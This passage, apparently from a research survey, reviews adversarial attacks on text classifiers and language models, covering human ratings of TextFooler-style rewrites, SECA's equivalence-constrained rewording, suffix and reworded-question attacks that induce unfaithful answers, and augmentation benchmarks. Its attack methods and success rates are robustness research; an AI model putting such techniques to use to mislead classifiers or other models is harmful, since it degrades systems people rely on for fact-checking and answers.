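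Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) developed the TextTrojaners attack in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. Raters judged that 7% of its rewrites preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Fazla and colleagues attribute the changed meanings to substitutes from a masked language model. They suspect that deleting words caused much of the nonsense, but substitution could produce it too. For example, one substitution changed a claim that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being together" to say that it "stopped being pants".

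Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, reviewed a selection of their team's changes. About half introduced false information, as when a "professional athlete" became a "professional maid". About a quarter reversed a statement, so that *Grease*, which "did not have a soundtrack", now "did include" one. Another 10% failed for other reasons, such as French words or nonsense, and only about 15% fully preserved the meaning.

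In fact-checking, changes like these can make the classifier's new answer correct. The easiest way to change the answer is often to change what the claim says, which helps explain success rates of 100%.

### Why the automatic scores were so high

OpenFact's BLEURT score of 0.82 is hard to reconcile with the 11% that raters accepted. Lewoniewski and colleagues think the gap arises because BLEURT is less sensitive than a human reader and because the score is averaged over sentences. In an invented example, a text consists of a claim and two sentences of evidence, and the attack alters only the claim. If the unchanged sentences score 0.96 each and the altered claim scores 0.54, the average is 0.82, even though a person reading the whole text sees a claim that is now false.

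A change is even harder to notice in a longer text. Lewoniewski and colleagues note that the contest's texts averaged about six sentences, and infer that most of each text's meaning survived even when one sentence was distorted. That is a fair defence when a classifier labels a news article by its overall style, but not in fact-checking, where the altered sentence may be the claim.

Selecting for high scores also inflated them. The TextTrojaners attack generated several successful rewrites of each text and kept the one with the highest BLEURT score, while the OpenFact team chose its methods to maximise the BODEGA score. Pombal and colleagues measured the same bias in translation.

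Some of the gap comes from the choice of task. The organisers picked fact-checking for the human ratings because small changes there can alter both the meaning and the label. Their guidelines also count any changed name, place or year as a change of meaning. The 7% and 11% are therefore not estimates for the contest's other four tasks. For example, a wrong year would seldom affect whether an article is labelled biased or neutral.

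SINAI's 99% has a different limitation, which is that raters judged only the meaning. The team replaced letters with similar-looking symbols, which leaves every word readable. Przybyła and colleagues point out that real readers may distrust a message with oddly shaped letters, and the contest did not measure that distrust.

### Graded ratings of suspicion and closeness

Tonni and colleagues had crowd workers rate 3,015 film-review sentences on a scale from 1 (very confident that a person wrote it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Workers saw one sentence at a time, without the original. Unaltered sentences averaged 2.05, compared with 2.23 for sentences altered by a genetic attack, 2.24 for TextFooler, 2.55 for an attack that introduces typos and 2.68 for BAE. Every average was below 3, the score for "uncertain", so workers leaned towards thinking that a person had written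 the text.

If scores of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, workers suspected 27% of the altered sentences, far fewer than the 60% in Dyrmishi's study. Tonni and colleagues therefore also counted every score above 1, which gives 71%, and consider this closer to the earlier result. But this also classes 61% of the unaltered sentences as suspicious, compared with 21% in Dyrmishi's study. The gap between altered and unaltered text is 10 percentage points with either threshold, compared with 39 in Dyrmishi's study. Dyrmishi's texts were often heavily altered, and readers had just assessed the grammar and clarity of each one, which may have made them more alert to oddities.

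Workers' expectations had a smaller effect. When Tonni and colleagues told a new group of workers that most of the sentences were altered, the overall average rose from 2.35 to 2.60, but unaltered sentences still had the lowest average and those altered by BAE had the highest.

Readers' suspicion ratings were almost unrelated to automatic measures of similarity to the original text. For eleven metrics, including BLEU, BERTScore and BLEURT, the correlations were between −0.14 and 0.02. A rewrite with a high similarity score may therefore still look suspicious to readers.

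Tonni and colleagues also trained a model to predict the ratings and added it to TextFooler as a constraint. They tested this on 23 sentences that the model had scored as suspicious. For 18 of them, most workers thought the constrained version looked more like human writing than the ordinary one. In one case, the ordinary attack changed "the skirmishes for power" to "the intermingled for power", while the constrained attack produced "the struggles for power", which also preserves the meaning better.

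In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) showed workers the original and rewritten texts, with the changed words in colour, and asked them to rate how close the two were from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). TextFooler's rewrites averaged 2.94 for film reviews and 2.82 for customer reviews from the website Trustpilot. Workers rated only about a tenth of the Trustpilot rewrites "very close". The Trustpilot classifier predicted the reviewer's gender, which rewording cannot change, so readers could not check whether the label still fitted the text.

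The study looked for kinds of change that readers find especially odd. Trustpilot rewrites that altered a name had a worse average score, 3.12. In one, a customer imported cables from "the us and porcelain" instead of "the us and china". Wrong word forms and foreign words had no statistically significant effect, and all three kinds of change together explained only 0.4% of the variation in scores. Closeness is also broader than semantic fidelity, so workers might rate a faithful paraphrase as quite different because it shares few words with the original.

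### How far raters agreed

The studies differ in what they can establish, partly because of how many people read each text.

| Study | Texts rated | Readers per text | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine attacks (2023) | over 3,000 short reviews | mostly one | average differences between attacks in label, meaning and suspicion |
| Equal strength (2020) | 50 per attack and setting | not stated | large differences between attacks that do similar damage |
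| CheckThat! (2024) | 100 per team | two or three | whether meaning survives in a task where details matter |
| Suspiciousness (2024) | 3,015 sentences | mostly one | whether altered text stands out when the original is absent |
| Closeness (2025) | 2,403 pairs | mostly one | an overall impression of difference |

One reader per text is enough to compare attacks, because individual misjudgements average out over many texts. A benchmark of valid examples needs several readers per text, because a single reader cannot establish that a particular text is valid.

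For the CheckThat! ratings, the first two raters had a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa measures how much agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the share of texts on which the two raters agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. The organisers' published labels, in CheckThat! Lab's *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset*, are 47% preserved, 36% changed and 17% nonsense. If both raters used the labels in these proportions, c is about 0.38 and p about 0.70, so roughly three pairs in ten needed a third rater. The ratings are good enough to separate SINAI's 99% from TextTrojaners' 7%, but they can't settle the order of teams at 14%, 11% and 7%.

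Both studies by Tonni and colleagues measure disagreement as the average distance of three ratings from their median. For example, ratings of 1, 2 and 4 have a median of 2 and distances of 1, 0 and 2, so the disagreement is 1. The maximum on a five-point scale is 1.33. Disagreement about suspiciousness averaged 0.61, which the researchers describe as a little under halfway between perfect agreement and maximum disagreement.

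These figures are more informative when compared with chance. The last column below shows roughly how much three people would disagree if they chose scores at random, in the proportions that each study reports.

| Ratings | Actual disagreement | Disagreement by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Suspiciousness of film reviews | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Closeness of film reviews | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Closeness of Trustpilot reviews | 0.62 | 0.56 |

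Workers agreed slightly more than expected by chance about how suspicious texts were, and somewhat more about how close film reviews were to the originals. Tonni and colleagues were surprised that seeing the original did not reduce disagreement, but it did reduce disagreement relative to chance. The suspicion ratings are noisy but still informative, since the model's predictions correlated with the median ratings at 0.515. Workers showed no sign of agreeing beyond chance about the Trustpilot reviews.

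The scale's unreliability undermines an experiment by Tonni and colleagues to improve TextFooler's Trustpilot rewrites. They took the 449 rewrites with bad scores (4 or 5) and generated new versions under rules against changing names, using mismatched word forms or adding foreign words. Workers gave 247 of the new versions (55%) a better score than the old ones. But texts selected for bad scores on an unreliable scale will usually score better when rated again, even if nobody changes them. If the scores were purely random, about 79% would improve.

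The researchers then kept the old version wherever the new one had not scored better, so the average was bound to improve. It went from 2.82 to 2.54. If workers had rated the old versions again alongside the new ones, the researchers could have seen how much of the improvement was real.

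## Attack experiments that enforce preserved meaning

In the previous section, readers judged texts after an attack had finished. In 2020, Morris and colleagues instead used readers' judgements to set an attack's limits in advance. They asked people how similar two words or two texts had to be for the meaning to survive, built the answers into TextFooler as constraints, and counted how many attacks still succeeded.

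### Asking about meaning instead of similarity

Earlier studies often asked people how "similar" a rewrite was to its original. Morris and colleagues expected this to inflate the ratings, because people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words. They ran their surveys on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, where a ready-made form offers answers from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar". A reader using that form could honestly give a high rating to the film review from the first section and its opposite, because the two differ only in "gladly" and "never".

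Morris and colleagues showed workers the two texts side by side, with the differing characters highlighted, and asked whether the changes "preserve the original meaning". Workers answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed that a rewrite should average at least 4, the score for "agree".

Neither of the two attacks they tested came close. TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28, and those of a 2018 genetic attack averaged 2.70, below the midpoint of the scale. One of TextFooler's rewrites changed the description of a film from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

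These averages come from 100 successful texts for each combination of attack and dataset, with ten answers per text. On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer, so the ratings are much more useful for comparing attacks than for deciding whether a single text is valid.

The paper's abstract also reports that 38% of rewrites introduced grammatical errors. This figure doesn't measure changes in meaning, since a sentence can gain a grammatical error and still mean the same thing. The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the rewrite than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's, and the 38% presumably pools the two.

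### TFAdjusted

To find better limits, Morris and colleagues first showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. They used the answers to set a minimum word similarity of 0.9. They then generated texts at five sentence similarity thresholds, from 0.95 to 0.99, and asked people whether 100 texts at each threshold preserved the original meaning. At 0.98, the people asked agreed on average that the meaning was preserved.

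The resulting attack, TFAdjusted, keeps TextFooler's greedy search. Besides the two thresholds, it uses a different sentence encoder, tuned on similarity ratings, and rejects swaps that add an error LanguageTool can detect. The next table compares the two attacks against BERT classifiers. SNLI and MNLI are collections of sentence pairs, and the classifier decides whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first.

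| Texts | TextFooler, meaning | TFAdjusted, meaning | TextFooler, success | TFAdjusted, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The higher ratings show that the new limits preserve meaning in the three kinds of review, which the drop in attack success alone would not show. Nobody rated the sentence pairs, so it is unclear whether thresholds tuned on reviews are strict enough for them, since changing one detail in a pair can change the correct answer.

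TFAdjusted's rewrites were also harder to spot. Workers could tell one-sentence reviews altered by TextFooler from unaltered ones 69.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for TFAdjusted and 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar, but their ten randomly chosen examples suggest a more cautious reading. TextFooler succeeded on nine of the ten reviews, and TFAdjusted, which has stricter limits, succeeded on one. Some of the lost successes were false because the attack had changed the meaning, as when "hardly memorable" became "just memorable". But the stricter limits also lost the change from "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which keeps the reviewer's faint praise. Chiang and Lee found that thresholds this high favour inflected forms over true synonyms. Such thresholds therefore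 remove valid attacks along with false ones, and they still let some false ones through, because an average rating of about 4 can include many texts with lower ratings.

### Which constraint did the work

Morris and colleagues removed TFAdjusted's constraints one at a time and measured attack success again.

| Texts | All constraints | Without grammar check | Without sentence threshold | Without word threshold |
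|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 13.9% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 87.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 5.3% | 5.8% | 22.9% | 74.6% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 10.6% | 11.6% | 28.7% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | 7.2% | 9.0% | 31.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI | 14.3% | 15.4% | 44.4% | 82.7% |

(The MNLI figure with all constraints is slightly different from the one in the previous table, and the paper doesn't explain why.)

The word threshold blocks by far the most attacks, and the grammar check blocks almost none that pass the other two constraints. We can't tell from this which constraint protects meaning best, because nobody rated the texts from these runs.

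The same method showed that TextFooler's apparent lead over the genetic attack came from its looser constraints. The TextFooler paper had reported a higher success rate than the genetic attack's, but the two attacks differed in both their search and their constraints. When both searches used the same constraints, the genetic search did slightly better than TextFooler's greedy search. This held under TFAdjusted's constraints and under TextFooler's looser ones, where the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of one-sentence reviews and the greedy search on 91.1%. Changing the constraints moved the success rate by more than 80 points, compared with less than 4 for changing the search.

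### Training on the adversarial text

Morris and colleagues also used both attacks to make training data. From 9,595 one-sentence film reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial texts and TFAdjusted produced 825. The team added each set to a copy of the original data and trained five BERT classifiers on each version for ten passes.

Adding TextFooler's texts to the training set lowered test accuracy somewhat, while adding TFAdjusted's raised it very slightly. TextFooler's unfaithful rewrites may have trained the classifier on wrong labels. But its texts made up 43% of the enlarged training set, compared with 8% for TFAdjusted's, so the quantity of odd text could also have caused the difference. Training on a random sample of 825 TextFooler texts would have separated the two explanations.

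Training on either set of adversarial examples did not make the classifiers significantly harder to attack. The TextFooler paper had reported that such training helps, while the genetic attack paper had found no effect. Morris and colleagues saw large differences in robustness between classifiers that differed only in their random starting point, and between stages of the same training run. They suggest the earlier improvement may have come from training only one classifier on each dataset, which happened to be more robust.

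### SECA and the test of equivalence

TFAdjusted can only swap one word for another, and it still relies on similarity scores. Later attacks on large language models reword the whole question and replace the score with a yes-or-no test of equivalence. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses algebra questions to explain why. "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" is very similar to the same question with 3p, but the answers are 12 and 8. "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" looks quite different from the first question but has the same answer.

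SECA applies this to multiple-choice questions. With w as the most likely wrong option, it tries to

maximise log P(w | x′) over all rewordings x′ with E(x, x′) = 1

Here E is 1 if a judge model finds that the rewording x′ and the original x meet five conditions, and 0 otherwise:

- Each question follows from the other.
- The rewording adds no information beyond the original and the answer options.
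- It leaves out nothing essential.
- It preserves the meaning.
- It has the same correct answer, which the judge can see.

A language model proposes rewordings, and the search keeps building on those that pass the test and make the wrong option most probable. This test has no threshold to tune, but the result now depends on the judge and its instructions.

One published series of rewordings shows how strict the judge was. It starts with "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" and ends with "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?" The final version drops "wild" and adds "historical." The correct option is probably still the same, so the label still applies even though the meaning has changed slightly.

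The experiments tested seven language models from 2023 to 2025 on 347 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions. All of them preferred the correct option when given the original wording. An attack counted as a success if, in at least one of 30 tries, the model chose a wrong option and gave a false or unfaithful explanation for it. The table covers three of the models on 218 questions. The last column multiplies SECA's success rate by the share of accepted rewordings that human checkers also judged equivalent.

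| Model | Original wording | SECA | SECA, adjusted for human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.2% | 80.3% | 54–62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 81.2% | 55–63% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2% | 36.9% | 25–29% |

The high rates for the original wording come from the 30 tries. These models pick their words partly at random, so a model with a 5% chance of failing on each try has a 79% chance of failing at least once in 30. The gap between the first two columns therefore matters more than SECA's rate alone.

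Liang and colleagues report no violations of equivalence for these three models, but they measured this with the same judge that they used as the filter in the search. They had two people check the judge on a set of examples. The judge accepted everything they considered equivalent, but one person rejected 23% of the rewordings it accepted, and the other rejected 32%.

The figures in the adjusted column are rough because the checked examples may not be typical of successful attacks, and some questions with a bad rewording would have produced an error even in their original wording. Still, the increase for Qwen remains after the adjustment, while the increase for the larger Llama model could disappear.

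### Rewording questions about a supplied text

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) studies language models that answer questions from a supplied text. An answer is faithful if the text supports it. The attack may change the question but not the text, so a rewording that preserves the question's meaning should get the same answer.

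The experiments covered ten language models and three datasets. FailSafeQA has questions about long financial filings, and ANAH-v2 covers general topics. FaithEval supplies deliberately false texts to test whether a model answers from the text or from what it learned in training. The attack search methods range from swapping single words, chosen with the help of BERT, to having a language model reword the whole question based on the target model's answer.

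For every search method, a result counts only if a judge model classifies the two questions as entailing each other and having the same correct answer. The reported valid success rates include only results that pass this test, as a share of the questions that the model initially answered faithfully.

The next table shows the share of faithful answers from the five commercial models before and after the attack, which used a version of SECA with access only to the models' answers.

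| Model | FailSafeQA | ANAH-v2 | FaithEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% → 84% | 100% → 86% | 86% → 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 98% → 72% | 100% → 78% | 84% → 42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 94% → 72% | 100% → 76% | 72% → 22% |
| GPT-5-chat | 96% → 82% | 100% → 90% | 92% → 38% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 98% → 46% | 100% → 60% | 82% → 36% |

The abstract highlights a fall of up to 50% for GPT-5-mini. The fall is in percentage points, from 72% to 22% on FaithEval, so the model lost about 70% of its faithful answers. GPT-5-chat fell 54 points on the same dataset. The paper reports 100 questions per dataset, but every figure in the table is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with 50 questions. With either sample size, differences of a few points mean little.

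Some of the failures are convincing. GPT-5-nano gave five subsidiaries when asked to list all those named in a company's latest filing, but only three when asked what the company's subsidiaries were according to its most recent filing. Gemini correctly said what would happen when farmers got rid of the hawks that ate their chickens, but said it could not answer when the question was reworded.

That refusal counts as an unfaithful answer because the text contained the information, though a refusal does much less harm than an invented fact. Refusals and hedges appeared in 23% of the commercial models' failures. For the open models, the share ranged from 33% to 56% depending on the attack, partly because several searches were designed to produce the phrase "Unable to answer".

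In FaithEval, an answer can be unfaithful to the text and still be true. One of its texts describes a contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils as non-infectious. After an attack, MiniMax called the disease a transmissible cancer, which is true but contradicts the text. The largest losses in the table are on this dataset, so they can include factually correct answers.

The judge also accepted some doubtful rewordings. In the Tasmanian devil case, the original question asked for the best description of the disease, while the rewording asked which "modern biological classification" best fits "an organism" that spreads in this way. Another rewording changed the "total number of shares" to the "total number per share". A third added the condition that a company's competitors "belong to the same industry".

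Human checks suggest that such cases are a minority. Sharma and colleagues had two people apply the judge's rules to 150 examples. One agreed with 82% of the judge's "equivalent" verdicts and the other with 89%. If the same rates held for the attacks on GPT-5-mini, its 50-point loss on FaithEval would shrink to between 41 and 45 points, which is still large.

### Similarity thresholds before a final check

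Running a judge on every candidate would take too much compute for searches that try thousands of word swaps, so Sharma and colleagues used cosine similarity during these searches and ran the judge at the end. To choose a threshold, they ran one word-swapping attack at six settings. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, as shares of all questions tried.

| Similarity threshold | Success before the judge | Rejected as not equivalent | Success after the judge |
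|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.80 | 100% | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| 0.85 | 100% | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 93.3% | 86.7% | 6.7% |
| 0.99 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |

At a similarity threshold of 0.80, every attack appeared to succeed, but the judge rejected 85.7% of the rewrites. Using the similarity score alone would have given a success rate of 100% instead of 14.3%. Even at a threshold of 0.99, the judge rejected three quarters of the apparent successes.

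Sharma and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.99 because it gave the highest final success rate for both models. The evidence for that choice is weak because the percentages are consistent with samples of only 14 or 15 questions, which means the best threshold had about three valid successes and the next best had two. The high rejection rates are much better supported, since they recur at every threshold and for the second model, Llama 3.2 1B.

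### Short suffixes

One attack leaves the question's wording alone and appends up to three tokens (words or pieces of words). Sharma and colleagues count the result as equivalent to the original because such a short suffix adds no content, though they say the attack is not strictly comparable with the others. It had the highest success rate against most of the open models, reaching 81.5% for Llama 3.2 3B on FaithEval.

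Their example is a question about what people first suspected had caused the 2017 earthquake in Pohang, South Korea. The attack adds a single "A" after the question mark. Llama 3.2 1B answered the original question correctly, but with the "A" added, it wrote its own list of four lettered options and chose a wrong one.

A person would take the stray letter for a typo, so it is reasonable to say that the question hasn't changed and the model failed. But a lone "A" also looks like the start of a list of options, and the model continued the list. The result belongs with those for typos because it is evidence about stray characters and provides little evidence about whether the model understands paraphrases.

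Limiting a suffix to three tokens also cannot guarantee equivalence. Adding "in one word" to a question stays within the limit but changes what a good answer looks like, so suffixes need the same equivalence check as any other rewrite.

### Edits without a search

The attacks described so far search for the most damaging rewrite. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) instead applies 15 fixed kinds of edit to six sets of multiple-choice questions, regardless of how the edits affect the model's answers. It defines preserved meaning by the task, so an edit is acceptable if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to find it.

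The next table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the edits when the models were given no worked examples. A negative number means accuracy improved.

| Model | Typos | Common words deleted | Runs of extra spaces | Quotation marks added at both ends | Sentence structure paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 8.3 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
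| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.1 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3 | 6.2 | 9.4 | 21.6 | −1.8 |

Romanou and colleagues report the largest loss as about 12% in their abstract but about 21% in their conclusion. The higher figure matches the effect of quotation marks on the small Llama model. Paraphrasing, which neither figure describes, lowered most models' scores by less than a point. GPT-5 was the exception, losing 5.7 points, but that estimate is highly uncertain. It ranged from 0.7 to 12.4 points when the researchers recalculated it with different mixtures of the six question sets.

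GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and about 98% of the ratings they received from three annotators were 4 or 5 out of 5. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model may also make questions easier by rewriting them in more standard wording. The small losses may therefore understate the effect of the more varied ways people phrase questions.

The typos, by contrast, are more frequent than most people's. By default, each word has a 50% chance of being misspelled. The questions still seem to keep their meaning. A judge model checked 2,400 questions with the four riskiest kinds of edit and flagged only five as having lost something essential, for example because the software had split a phrase such as "greater than". Three experts checked a smaller sample, and the judge model's verdicts matched theirs 94% of the time.

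This check did not cover programming tasks, where word-level edits cut Qwen's success rate from 37.2% to 0.9%. Models often copied the altered words into their programs, writing "numbe r" for "number", so the code would not run. A space inside a name changes what a program means, and an assistant that reproduces it has arguably followed the prompt.

### Changes in ranking

A single kind of edit changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. This count includes cases where only two neighbouring models swapped places, and the changes were usually modest.

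Romanou and colleagues measured it with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With six models it is

1 − (sum of squared changes in position) / 35

One swap between neighbours moves two models by one place each, so the sum is 2 and the correlation is 0.94. Two separate swaps give 0.89. For paraphrases without worked examples, the average correlation was between 0.84 and 0.89, equivalent to roughly two or three swaps. Adding line breaks or quotation marks changed the ranking more, with averages of 0.63 and 0.67. These changes matter when choosing between two models with close scores, but a model far ahead of the others will usually stay ahead.

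### Average wording and worst wording

Average accuracy can hide a good deal of instability, as in Tran's experiment with easily confused words. Romanou and colleagues separate this instability from differences in how hard the questions are. Let aᵢ be the share of wordings for which a model answers question i correctly, and let a be the average of these shares. Then

a(1 − a) = variance of aᵢ + average of aᵢ(1 − aᵢ)

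The left side is the total variance of right and wrong answers. The first term on the right comes from some questions being harder than others, and the second from the same question getting different results in different wordings.

Suppose a model always gets 70 out of 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets the other 20 right in half the wordings. Its accuracy is 80%, and the total variance is 0.16. The 20 unstable questions contribute 0.05, or 31% of the total. In the actual experiments, this share was roughly half for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones, although random differences between runs may have inflated the commercial figures.

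The same invented model is 80% accurate when a user words each question at random, but 70% accurate when an attacker can try every wording, because all 20 unstable questions then fail. The gap can be much larger when there are more wordings to try. SECA's settings allow up to 270 rewordings of a question. If one faithful rewording in 100 causes an error, and the errors are independent, a user who asks once gets an error 1% of the time, while a search through all 270 finds one 93% of the time.

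Both numbers would be correct, but they measure different things. The average shows how often a company's customers will get a worse answer because of how they phrase things. The worst case matters when someone is deliberately looking for a failure, or when a single failure would be very damaging. The 50-point fall for GPT-5-mini is a worst-case figure, so it doesn't measure the effect of ordinary rewording.

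Romanou and colleagues also found that applying two kinds of edit in succession lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, far more than a single edit did. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering improved its overall accuracy, but only reduced its average loss from three word-level edits from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

### Comparing the 2020 and 2026 results

TFAdjusted succeeded on 5% to 15% of texts in 2020, while the reworded questions of 2026 caused much higher failure rates in several newer and far more capable models. The experiments differ in nearly everything that affects the result, so this comparison doesn't show that models have become more fragile.

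| Experiment | Permitted changes | Test of meaning | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFAdjusted | single words | similarity thresholds set from human ratings | a wrong label |
| SECA | the whole question | judge model, five conditions | a wrong option with a false explanation, at least once in 30 tries |
| Supplied texts | words, the whole question or a short suffix | judge model, mutual entailment | an answer that the text doesn't support, or a refusal |
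| Brittlebench | 15 fixed edits, no search | unchanged correct answer | a wrong option |

A BERT classifier trained for one task chooses among only two or three labels, whereas a language model that writes free text can fail in more ways, such as leaving out an item, misreading a passage or refusing to answer. The tests of meaning also differ, since TFAdjusted's thresholds reject many good paraphrases that a judge model would accept, and judge models accept some rewordings that people reject.

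Sharma and colleagues ran several attacks on the same five open models, with the same questions and final judge, so their results allow a better comparison. The averages below cover all fifteen combinations of model and dataset.

| Attack | How it changes the question | Average valid success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | swaps words | 2% |
| GCG | swaps words | 11% |
| PAIR | rewords the whole question | 21% |
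| SECA | rewords the whole question | 34% |
| SRA | adds a short suffix | 47% |

Word swaps still rarely succeed under a strict test of equivalence, much as in the TFAdjusted experiments on BERT. Attacks that reword the whole question produce two to three times as many valid failures as the better of the two word-swapping attacks. Much of the gap between the older and newer results therefore probably comes from how much of the text the attacks could rewrite.

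All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Sharma and colleagues tested mostly small models without extended reasoning, and they leave open whether larger reasoning models fail in the same way.

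## Training experiments with augmented text

An attack needs only one rewrite that makes a model err, but augmented text has to improve the model's average performance. New wording can make a sentiment classifier less dependent on the exact words in its training data, for example by teaching it that "syrupy" is the same complaint as "sugary". Extra examples of a rare class can also stop a classifier from ignoring that class. If only 1% of comments express grief, a classifier can label 99% of them correctly without ever predicting grief, so ordinary training does little to correct it. Plain copies of the existing grief examples would also help with this.

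Augmented text can also do harm, most obviously when a change in meaning has made the label wrong. A rewrite with the correct label can still be unlike anything the model will meet in use, as when a language model turns short, misspelled comments into tidy paragraphs. Either fault could explain why accuracy fell when Morris and colleagues trained classifiers on TextFooler's output. (Counterfactual data, in which people change the meaning on purpose and update the label, is a separate method.)

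The best-known simple method is Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), which Wei and Zou published in 2019. It replaces random words with synonyms and inserts, swaps and deletes words. According to *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, it improved results on five benchmarks and could roughly halve the training data needed. EDA doesn't check whether the meaning has changed, so it may delete "never" from "I would never watch this film again" and keep the label "negative". A 2021 variant called AEDA only inserts punctuation marks, which makes such errors much less likely. AEDA did better than EDA on the same benchmarks without adding any new words, which was early evidence that new wording may not be the main source of the gains.

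### Affinity and diversity

Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, proposed two measures for predicting whether an augmentation will help. Their experiments used images, but researchers have since borrowed both terms for text. Affinity is

affinity = A(m, D′) − A(m, D)

where m is a model trained on unaltered data, D is a set of held-out examples, D′ is the same set after augmentation, and A is accuracy. If the model gets 90% of the held-out reviews right before rewriting and 84% after, affinity is −6 points. Diversity is the final training loss of a model trained on the augmented data, on the reasoning that varied data is harder to fit.

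Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tried 204 augmentations on a collection of small pictures and 223 on a larger collection. Neither affinity nor diversity alone predicted accuracy. Among augmentations that were similar on one measure, those that scored higher on the other generally did better. Some useful augmentations had very low affinity. For example, blanking out a square of each picture lowered the original model's accuracy by more than 15 points, but training on such pictures raised test accuracy by more than 2 points.

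Neither affinity nor diversity tests semantic fidelity. Affinity falls when a rewrite has the wrong label, but also when a faithful rewrite exposes a real error, and that rewrite may be a very good training example. A set of adversarial texts would have the lowest possible affinity even if every text were valid. Wrong labels raise diversity because they are hard to fit and so increase the training loss. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues point out that a search maximising only this loss would end up erasing all the information in the images.

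The terms also have several definitions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) defines affinity as a ratio of the two accuracies and lists "faithfulness" and "validity" among its other names, although a high ratio guarantees neither. *DivAug* (2021) found a partial trade-off between diversity and affinity and suggested that there may be a best balance between them.

### The August 2026 benchmark

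*Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, by Keito Inoshita, compares 11 augmentation methods on seven English datasets with 2 to 28 classes each. Each run starts with 5,000 training examples, adds about the same number of augmented ones, and trains DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Inoshita repeated every combination with five random seeds.

The reference method, EmbSMOTE, encodes the training examples, picks a point between two neighbours of the same class, and returns the training example of that class nearest to the point. The augmented set therefore consists entirely of repeated training examples, so its labels are as reliable as those in the original data.

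The results are macro F1 scores. A class's F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro F1 is the unweighted average across classes, so a class with three examples counts as much as one with a thousand. The table covers one balanced dataset and three imbalanced ones about emotions. CIEGAD, a method from Inoshita's own earlier work, groups each class's examples into clusters, uses a language model to generate new text to fit each cluster, and filters the output with a judge model.

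| Augmentation | News, 4 classes | Emotions, 6 | Emotions, 13 | Emotions, 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 0.801 | 0.460 | 0.182 |
| EDA | 0.910 | 0.861 | 0.590 | 0.277 |
| AEDA (punctuation) | 0.911 | 0.869 | 0.596 | 0.284 |
| Back-translation | 0.913 | 0.850 | 0.595 | 0.277 |
| EmbSMOTE (real examples) | 0.911 | 0.860 | 0.597 | 0.292 |
| Paraphrases by a language model | 0.909 | 0.823 | 0.557 | 0.237 |
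| CIEGAD | 0.904 | 0.821 | 0.521 | 0.229 |

The choice of augmentation method hardly matters on balanced data. On the emotion data, the four older methods beat the language-model methods. The gap of about 0.063 given in the abstract is EmbSMOTE's lead over CIEGAD on the 28 emotions. Its lead over the other language-model methods on the same data ranged from 0.035 to 0.089.

Inoshita also measured how properties of the augmented text correlated with macro F1 across methods. The share of unique texts did not usefully predict macro F1, with an average correlation of −0.166. The type-token ratio, a measure of vocabulary breadth, had a correlation of 0.514. Longer text was associated with slightly worse results (−0.335).

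### Does class structure explain the result?

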